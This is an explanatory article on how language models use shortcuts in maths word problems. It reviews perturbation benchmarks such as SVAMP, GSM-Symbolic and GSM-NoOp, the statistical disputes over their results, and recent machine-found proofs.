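# Shortcuts in language-model mathematical reasoning and how they fail on changed problems

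## What a shortcut is and how a changed problem reveals it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about how such models solve mathematics problems. One account is that they often rely on shortcuts, which are rules a model learned because some feature usually accompanied the right answer in its training data. A shortcut works on familiar problems but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. For example, the word "left" in a word problem usually goes with subtraction, but its presence doesn't make subtraction correct. Most of the evidence on shortcuts in mathematics comes from experiments in which researchers alter a problem in a controlled way (a perturbation) and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

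### How training can produce a shortcut

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A language model uses them to compute, for a given text, the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Models can be trained on mathematics with the same loss. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used it to further train OpenAI's GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school problems with written solutions.

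The loss depends on the output alone. If two models give the same probabilities they have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 word problems with the word "left". Of these, 950 need subtraction ("Ana had 9 plums and ate 4; how many are left?") and 50 need addition ("Ana left 4 plums at home and 5 at school; how many is that?"). A model that works out each situation gets all 1,000 right, while one that subtracts whenever it sees "left" gets 950 right, or 95%. If we then test the same two models, without further training, on a new set in which half of the "left" problems need addition, the first still scores 100%, but the second scores 50%, a fall of 45 percentage points (pp).

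The loss also shows why a model might rely on the word "left". If we treat the choice between adding and subtracting as a single prediction, a model that gives each operation a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A model that has learned only to give subtraction a probability of 0.95 when "left" appears has an average loss of −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), about 0.20, which is roughly 70% lower. The remaining loss still pushes training toward a better rule, but that push comes from one problem in twenty and would disappear if all 1,000 problems needed subtraction.

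Rewarding correct final answers, instead of a match with a written solution, does not solve this problem. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a second network, a verifier, to judge solutions, and they labelled each training solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and these were also labelled correct. Flawed reasoning can likewise be rewarded whenever the reward depends only on the final answer, as it often does for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps) before they answer.

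A distribution is the range of problems a model meets and how often each kind occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model met in training or in an earlier test and those it meets later. Problems are out-of-distribution if they are rare in or absent from the training data in some stated respect. The respect matters because a problem can have familiar wording and an unfamiliar solution. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data even though the feature does not determine the answer, such as the link between "left" and subtraction. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, which lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. It differs from a shortcut because such recall helps with one problem, whereas a shortcut helps with a whole class of them.

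Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped a range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists other names for it, including "right for wrong reasons" and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned to use location. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based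 on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same distribution can distinguish these rules. A changed test exposes only the shortcuts it breaks, so randomising the sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule.

They say more data of the same kind rarely helps because it carries the same bias. They add that the usual loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

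*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes two situations in which a model can learn a shortcut. In the first, the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, so a network that diagnoses lesions from photographs gets its best training score by using the ink. In the second, several rules score equally well in training and nothing in the data favours the sound one. Which rule the network learns may then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that differed only in such choices, and found that they scored alike on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests.

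Mathematics looks closer to the latter case. The text of a well-posed problem fixes its answer, so a sound method never scores worse than a shortcut on correctly marked training problems. A failure in one model therefore might not appear in another with the same training data and the same score on ordinary problems. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns that a model may do well on out-of-distribution data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

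### Word problems without the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) gave the classic demonstration of shortcuts in mathematics in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*. They studied small networks, far weaker than current language models, that turned primary-school word problems into equations. They trained the networks on whole problems, then tested them on problems with the final question deleted, which strictly speaking cannot be solved. The best network still gave the expected equation for 77.7% of the problems in one standard collection, MAWPS, and 64.4% in another, ASDiv-A, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% when the questions were included.

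This shows that the stories alone predicted most of the equations. The network may still have used the question when it had one, since without it any solver could only guess from the story. Patel and colleagues therefore split the ASDiv-A problems by whether the network had solved them with the question missing. Given the full text, it solved 92.8% of the problems it had solved without the question and 63.3% of the rest. So it did make some use of the question, though much of its success came from problems it could solve without it.

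A cruder network, with no information about word order, still reached 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A, and Patel and colleagues could see which word it relied on most. When John delivers 3 letters at every house and there are 8 houses, the network attends to "every" and correctly multiplies. When he delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visited, the network attends to "every" and multiplies again, returning 72 instead of 8. Patel and colleagues noted that other models need not work this way. They claimed only that a model can score well on these collections with a rule this brittle.

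### Three kinds of changed problem

They then built a harder test, SVAMP, by writing 1,000 variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A. The table below adapts one of their examples and adds a version with a missing number. Its last column gives the result of taking a simple shortcut, which means taking the first number of pens that someone had and subtracting the number given.

| Version | Problem | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
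|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Jack gave Mary 3. How many does Jack have now? | 5 | 5 |
| Same answer | Jack gave Mary 3 pens. Jack had 8 at the start and Mary 5. How many does Jack have now? | 5 | 5 |
| New answer | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Mary gave Jack 3. How many does Jack have now? | 11 | 5 |
| No answer | Jack had some pens and Mary had 5. Jack gave Mary 3. How many does Jack have now? | none | 2 |

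An answer-preserving change, such as reordering sentences or adding a distractor (information with no bearing on the answer), catches a model that reacts to irrelevant details. It cannot catch a model that ignores relevant ones, so the shortcut in the table passes this kind of test but fails when a change alters the answer. The mildest of these answer-altering changes are template tests, which swap the names and numbers in a fixed problem so that the old method gives a new answer. A method-changing edit is more severe because, though small, it makes the old method stop working. A problem with no answer tests whether the model detects missing or contradictory information, and any model that always produces a number will fail it.

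Average scores on the old and new problems can hide changes on individual items, because gains on some can offset losses on others. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, which compare a model's outputs within matched sets of inputs that differ by a known modification. Some later work also estimates how much of the change in an answer is caused by the surface wording.

### What else can lower the score

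The best network scored 43.8% on SVAMP. Even a drop this large doesn't prove that the network relied on shortcuts, because a changed problem can lower accuracy for at least six reasons, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

- A shortcut. The model applied a rule that the change broke. The wrong answers should then be the ones that the rule produces, such as 5 pens when Mary is the giver.
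- Memorised test items. Contamination raised the score on the original problems, and the changed ones show the model's ordinary ability. The fall should disappear if the originals are too new to have been in the training data.
- A harder problem. The change brought more steps, larger numbers or a longer text. A solver with a sound method would make more mistakes too.
- An ambiguous problem. The new wording allows a second reading, or the answer key is wrong. Careful people would then also depart from the key.
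- A failure to read the input. The text arrived in a form that the model handles badly, scrambled for example, and the mathematics hardly came into play. Such a model should have trouble even repeating the problem.
- Chance. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 90% on both versions. With 100 separate problems in each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100), about 4 pp, so a gap of 8 pp is only borderline evidence of anything. With 1,000 problems in each it is about 1.3 pp.

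The SVAMP result holds up fairly well against other explanations. The dataset is too large for chance to explain the 38 pp fall from ASDiv-A, and an outside volunteer checked the grammar and logic of every problem. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because the ASDiv-A score came from problems held back from training. Difficulty is a more plausible cause, because many of the variations add a number to the text, and the network was already poor at problems with three numbers on ASDiv-A (59.0%, against 93.3% with two). On SVAMP it scored 25.4% with three numbers and 78.3% with two. Extra numbers therefore account for part of the overall fall, but scores on SVAMP are still 15 to 34 pp lower than on ASDiv-A when the problems contain equally many numbers.

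The best evidence for a shortcut is which problems the networks got wrong. Leaving out problems with an altered question raised the best score by 13.7 percentage points, while leaving out those that turned a known quantity into the unknown lowered it by 10.2 points. Patel and colleagues observe that most of the latter looked almost exactly like problems from the training data. When they added SVAMP problems to the training data, the best network reached about 65% on unseen ones, which suggests that the networks had failed partly because the problems were unfamiliar.

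Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and are difficult for most current models. Choosing difficult tests keeps a benchmark informative, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### From school problems to open problems

Much larger, general-purpose models still used shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models of the GPT-4 generation whether the second of two sentences followed from the first. "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" contains the words "the professor recommended the bankers" but does not imply them. On pairs of this type, Google's Gemini-Pro was right 88.6% of the time when the second sentence followed and 48.6% when it did not. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini-Pro's accuracy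 when the second sentence did not follow to 56.3%, but lowered GPT-4's from 73.5% to 61.3%. Across all their tests, however, they found that such reasoning reduced reliance on shortcuts. This task was language inference, not mathematics, and the models are now several generations old.

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, became the standard test in mathematics. It has about 8,500 school problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,000 of them are reserved for testing. People wrote the problems, and the designers avoided ones that shared a template so that a good score would reflect more than familiarity with a pattern. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so a score in the high nineties may be about the highest the test can measure. Writing out the steps made a large difference from the start. One of the smaller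 models got 20.6% right when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. Mint reports that OpenAI's 2021 system scored 55% on a test where children between nine and twelve scored 60%, and that the company's best model easily passed the same test in 2023.

The best systems now work at a much higher level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found it very hard to learn from. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician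 just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by computer within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Such systems can do mathematics, so the open question is where they are unreliable. Alpöge used Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a system could fail many times and still deliver a correct result. Someone who asks a model a single question and acts on the answer has no such check to catch errors.

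## New names and numbers in old problems: GSM-Symbolic

By 2024 the test questions in GSM8K had been public for three years, so models could have been trained on them. In October of that year, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Apple and Washington State University, tested 25 models on 100 of these questions, each rewritten in 50 versions with different names and numbers. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The team took this as a sign that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and do not reason in a strict sense. Other researchers have since re-examined the results and found that chance and the larger numbers in the new versions account for part of the drop.

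### From one problem to fifty versions

In one of the 100 problems, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. Then she buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The team turned this into a template by replacing the name and numbers with variables and giving each numerical variable a range. The blocks, animals and rings could each number between 5 and 100, the balls between 85 and 200, and the total between 100 and 500. The team also set conditions that keep the question and its answer correct. Here the four kinds of toy must add up to the total, and in many other problems a division must give a whole number. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, so the tube holds 90 balls. Solving it takes the same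 two additions and one subtraction as the original.

A mistake in a template would spoil all 50 versions, so software confirmed that no original values remained in the template, that the original values met its conditions, and that they produced the original answer. People also read ten versions from each template. After testing the models, the team reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

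Each prompt contained eight solved examples followed by the question, and the models wrote out their steps before answering. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models, were exceptions because their interface did not offer this setting. The team arranged the 5,000 new questions in 50 sets, each with one new version of each of the 100 original problems. Each model therefore had one score on the originals and 50 on the new versions.

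### What the models scored

Scores varied from set to set, with more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst sets for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the model's 50 scores on the new sets. Phi-3.5-mini got 88.0% of the originals right and averaged 82.1% on the new versions, while the older Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The strongest models lost less. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9% and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while o1-mini scored 1.5 percentage points higher on the new versions.

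The team changed only the names in some runs and only the numbers in others. With new names, the average score stayed close to the score on the original problems. New numbers lowered the average and widened the spread of scores, and changing names and numbers together made both effects larger.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized from these results, and from lower scores on longer problems, that the models match a question to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps. They argued that a solver that had worked out the steps would do equally well on every version of a problem, since every version needs the same steps. They also suggested that contamination might explain the high scores on the originals, which later tests with newly written problems examine more directly. Scores fell much more on a further variant that adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem.

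### How much of the spread is chance

If a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. Among 50 such scores, the highest typically exceeds the lowest by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 16 points. Ranges of 12 and 15 points are therefore about what chance alone would produce.

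For a model that averages 85%, 3.6 pp is also the largest standard deviation that this kind of luck can produce. Differences in difficulty between problems lower it, because a problem that the model always solves or always fails adds nothing to the variation between sets. The reported standard deviations are below the limit for each model's average score: 3.0 pp for Gemma2-9B, against a limit of 4.1 pp, and 3.4 pp for Phi-3.5-mini, against 3.8 pp.

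Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticize the study on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They point out that solving a word problem involves choosing the operations and then carrying them out. A model that always chose correctly could still make arithmetic mistakes, as people do, so its score would vary from set to set.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver that understands a simple problem should get the same result, right or wrong, on every version with new names as on the original, rather than succeed with some fixed probability each time. The spread should then be close to zero, as they believe it would be for people who can write down their working.

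Both sides have a point, because a spread in scores can be unsurprising and still reveal inconsistency. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how inconsistent a model is. If a model solves a given problem's versions with probability p, it gets exactly one of two random versions right with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a set's score is the average of p(1 − p) over the 100 problems, divided by 100. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation of 3.0 pp therefore implies that it gets one of two versions right and the other wrong about 18% of the time. For GPT-4o the figure is about 7%.

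The models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but this alone doesn't show that they used a shortcut, because arithmetic errors would have the same effect. Such errors are a less natural explanation when only the names changed, since the calculations stayed the same, and Mirzadeh and colleagues observe that Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. But average scores barely changed when the names did, and a model that depended on the exact wording of the test questions should have lost more.

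### Whether the new numbers were harder

Ivanova and colleagues found a flaw in the published template for the toy problem. The template requires at least 100 toys in total and at least 85 balls, but the original problem had 62 toys and 14 balls. It therefore cannot generate the original problem, and every version it produces involves larger numbers.

They estimated how much this lowers accuracy by giving two models simple additions and measuring how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three sums in the problem about toys right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. That difference of 4.5 percentage points is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points between the originals and the new versions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, the difference was only 0.8 points. These figures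 come from one template out of 100, and the estimates for Phi-3.5-mini look too low. The model got 88.0% of the originals right, and many of those take several operations, so its arithmetic in written-out solutions must usually be better than the estimates imply.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answer this in an appendix to the revised paper. They explain that they needed somewhat wider number ranges because many combinations of values break a template's conditions, and each template must still yield enough versions. The new answers have three digits more often and one or two less often, but they found the models nearly perfect at adding and subtracting numbers of up to four digits. Of the equations that the instruction-following version of Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions.

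That small gap grows over several steps. If a solution has four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, or by about 2 pp. The same model lost 7.9 pp, so by this rough estimate arithmetic errors explain a noticeable part of its fall but not most of it.

Researchers disagree about whether the models' drops in accuracy are larger than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether each model's average over the 50 new scores differed from its score on the original questions, treating the original score as exact. They found nearly every difference statistically significant. But the original score is based on only 100 questions, so it could be several points too high or too low. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this by using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so large a gap if the true accuracies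 were equal. They found that three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions.

Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general fall when they analyzed the models together. They used only one model from each of seven families because many of the 25 are closely related. A fall this consistent would occur by chance about 5% of the time with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and about 8% of the time with the smallest (p = 0.078).

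Two of the four significant results may come from a clerical error. In the published table, Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B each have the same average on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, despite quite different scores on the originals, so the numbers look copied from one row to another. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, whereas the published table shows a fall from 50.0% to 25.6%. Llama3-8B fell by 7.6 percentage points in the rerun but rose by 13.6 in the published table.

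### Comparing each problem with its own versions

Fisher's test treats the originals and the new versions as unrelated questions, which discards useful information. Each new version has a partner among the originals, and a problem that a model finds hard in one version is usually hard in the others. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for such groups. They applied it to 20 of the open-weight models, none with more than 27 billion parameters. For each language model it takes the form

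ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

where p is the probability of a correct answer and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. The term u says how easy this particular problem is for the language model. It differs from problem to problem, while b, the effect of being a new version, is the same for all of them. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.33, so on a problem where the model had a 90% chance with the original (odds of 9 to 1), it would have odds of about 3 to 1 with a new version, or a 75% chance. To see how far luck could shift such estimates, they redrew the 100 problems at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted the equation each time.

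Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

The other 12 models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all 20. With 100 original questions, a real fall of that size is often not statistically significant. However, all the models answered the same questions, so if the originals happen to be slightly easier than their new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new ones.

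The originals do have smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of problems. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) was 0.12, so for some cut-off, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.001), and it contradicts the claim in the revised *GSM-Symbolic* appendix that the range did not grow significantly.

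To allow for this, they gave each question a score γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its γ is about 5.1. With 71, 47, 30 and 238, γ is about 7.4. They then added γ to the equation and estimated b again. The table gives the results for the eight models. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the originals and the new versions.

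| Model | Fall on new versions (pp) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma2-9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma-7B-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
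| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers explain the statistical significance in half of the eight cases, but the odds ratios suggest a smaller role. On the equation's logarithmic scale, controlling for number size removes about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini but only about a fifth for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B-it. The effects for those two Gemma models lost significance mainly because they were already close to the threshold. For Gemma2-9B, Mathstral and Llama3-8B, the effect hardly changed. The measure γ is rough, as its designers acknowledge, because it ignores fractions, decimals and the operations a problem needs.

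### The same models with other prompts

Długosz and colleagues rewrote the prompt's eight solved examples in four ways. One version only reworded them, and another put the known quantities, the target and the solution under separate headings. The other two replaced the written solution with a short Python program that a computer ran, so the language model no longer had to do the arithmetic. If the new versions of the problems exposed a single weakness, the eight models should react alike to these prompt changes.

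Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions with both worded formats, by 8.0 and 17.0 percentage points, but not with either kind of program, so its main problem was probably arithmetic. Adjusting for number size had removed little of its drop, which may mean that the adjustment is rough.

Gemma2-9B and Mathstral did significantly worse on the new versions only with the original prompt, and number size had no clear effect on them with that prompt. Długosz and colleagues can explain these drops only by patterns learned in training. With headings in the prompt, Gemma2-9B's score rose from 61.1% to 71.2% on the new versions, but only from 69.0% to 72.0% on the originals. These two models are the best candidates for the kind of imitation Mirzadeh and colleagues had in mind, but a model that is merely sensitive to prompt format could produce the same result.

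For Gemma-2B, the fall was 10.1 pp with the simple rewording and disappeared with headings. The proposed explanation is that the model loses track of which number belongs to which object, and that headings help it keep track. The scores support this only weakly, because the gap closed mostly through a drop in the score on the originals, from 21% to 12%. Llama3-8B's score on the originals dropped from 55% to 21% with the rewording and to 16% with headings, and the model often returned nothing. It apparently could not follow the unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time.

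A response scored as one wrong answer can also contain several mistakes. Given the toy problem with 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 added these numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted in the wrong order, taking the total of 238 from 158 to get −80, and incorrectly stated that the problem contained an error.

### Adding clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the length of the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces it to $18. The table shows average accuracy in percent for six of the models.

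| Model | One clause fewer | Usual length | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

For most models, accuracy fell faster with each added clause and varied more between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues take both as signs that finding a matching pattern becomes harder as problems get longer. Ivanova and colleagues note that the growing spread doesn't need this explanation, because chance variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and its answers are independent, the standard deviation should rise from 3.0 to 4.9 percentage points.

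The fall in accuracy is larger than arithmetic errors can easily explain. When two clauses were added to the problems, the instruction-following version of Gemma2-9B still got 97.1% of its equations right. If these problems need six equations where the usual ones need four, the chance of an error-free calculation falls from about 93% to 84%, but the model's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Most of the loss must come from choosing the wrong operations or missing a condition.

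Longer problems are harder for any solver, and GSM-Symbolic reports no human scores on them. According to the paper, an added clause need not add exactly one step, so accuracy may fall faster with each added clause only because the later clauses are more demanding. o1-preview did slightly better with two added clauses than with none, which is difficult to reconcile with a general inability to reason.

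A small training experiment gives better evidence about shortcuts. The team fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from 50 other templates. The model improved slightly on new problems with one added clause and got worse on those with two. It evidently learned something narrower than a general method for handling conditions, though this is a single result for one small model.

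### Later tests that change the numbers

The re-analysis covers only small models from 2024 or earlier. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tested three larger open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters), Gemma4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They wanted to change numbers without making them large or writing templates by hand.

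Their procedure starts from a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. A language model writes the solution as a formula, April + April/2, and a program confirms that it gives the known answer of 72. Within stated limits, the language model then proposes new values, here 30 clips and "a fifth as many". The program puts them into the same formula to compute the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the language model lists the phrases to change, and the program replaces only those. This step guards against leftover details, such as an old number that the problem mentions a second time.

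On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12.2 to 25.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On two older collections of shorter problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

These drops are far larger than the 0.1 pp that GPT-4o lost two years earlier, probably in part because of how Barker and colleagues chose their problems. They kept only originals that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. A model that usually gets 95% of similar problems right would score 100% on these originals and 95% on new versions, even if the new versions were no harder. The selection also contains 1,885 GSM8K problems, but the test set has only 1,319, so at least 566 come from the published training set. Familiarity with the originals is therefore even more likely than in *GSM-Symbolic*.

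Faulty new problems are another possible cause. The automatic checks reduce errors but don't rule them out, and longer problems leave more room for them, which would fit the good results on the shorter collections. But all three models were tested on the same new problems, and a wrong answer key should lower every model's score. Since the least affected model lost about 12 percentage points, faulty questions can hardly explain much more than that in the model that lost 26. Some of the remaining difference must come from the models themselves, whether from arithmetic, from changed relations such as "a fifth as many" or from dependence on the familiar values.

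In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) left the numbers in GSM8K problems unchanged and inserted unrelated sentences, some with numbers and some without. Adding one sentence without a number made little difference to the accuracy of most of the 13 models. Adding one with a number lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 94.1% to 84.5%. When there were twice as many inserted sentences as original ones, o3 still scored 93.9%, but the small Gemma2-2B-it fell from 63.5% to 12.0%.

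Larger sums cannot be the cause, because the correct calculation never changed. However, the two kinds of sentence differed in more than whether they contained numbers. Sun and colleagues took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems, while those without numbers were general statements about subjects such as history, nature and daily life. A sentence from another word problem resembles part of the story even without its number, so a model may be more likely to use it.

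## A sentence that should not matter: GSM-NoOp

Shi, Chen and colleagues first added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), and found that OpenAI's models of the time made many more mistakes. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added sentences that seem relevant, in a test called GSM-NoOp, and most of the models they tested lost more than half of their accuracy. They concluded that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. That conclusion depends on the added sentences being irrelevant, and a 2026 replication gives reason to doubt that they were.

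### The first test, GSM-IC

In one problem from Shi and colleagues, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago.

The team started from 100 problems and used templates to generate extra sentences that varied in three ways. A sentence could be on or off the problem's topic, its subject could be a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and its number could be similar in size to the problem's numbers or very different. The team checked by hand that every sentence was acceptable English and did not change the answer. This produced 58,052 problems, and the team used 4,000 of them, about 40 for each original.

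With one solved example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an added sentence. Luck on the originals may explain part of the drop, because Shi and colleagues kept only originals that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Codex solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a strict measure, since even a model with a 98% chance of solving each of 40 versions would solve all 40 less than half the time.

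Taking the most common answer among 20 attempts raised the score to 88.1%. The best method, which also split each problem into smaller questions, reached 93.4% and solved 45 of the 100 problems in every version. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have solved only about 7 in every version, so the distractors must have caused far more mistakes on some problems than on others.

The topic of the added sentence made the largest difference. Codex scored 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. The size of the number in the sentence changed the score by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the added sentences contained a number, so a model that used every number should have done badly in both cases.

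The wrong answers also differed in kind, and not all of them came from using a number just because it was there. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, which costs her $48 a year, and the added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. One solution used the 10 in place of the 2 and gave $960. Another did not use the 10 but failed to account for each bar lasting two months, and gave $96.

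Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised the score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and showing it a solved example that contained a distractor raised it to 76.8%. Neither change noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

### Five small kiwis

The best-known problem in GSM-NoOp asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. It adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

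This is said to reveal a shortcut of using every number in a problem. School problems seldom contain unneeded numbers, so the shortcut nearly always works on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only the necessary information, and that similar remarks in those problems had called for subtraction. They also observed models treating mentions of a discount as multiplication, whatever the context.

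The table shows average accuracy in percent on the rewritten problems of GSM-Symbolic, with and without an added sentence of this type.

| Model | Without | With | Fall (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 74.0 | 20.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
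| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

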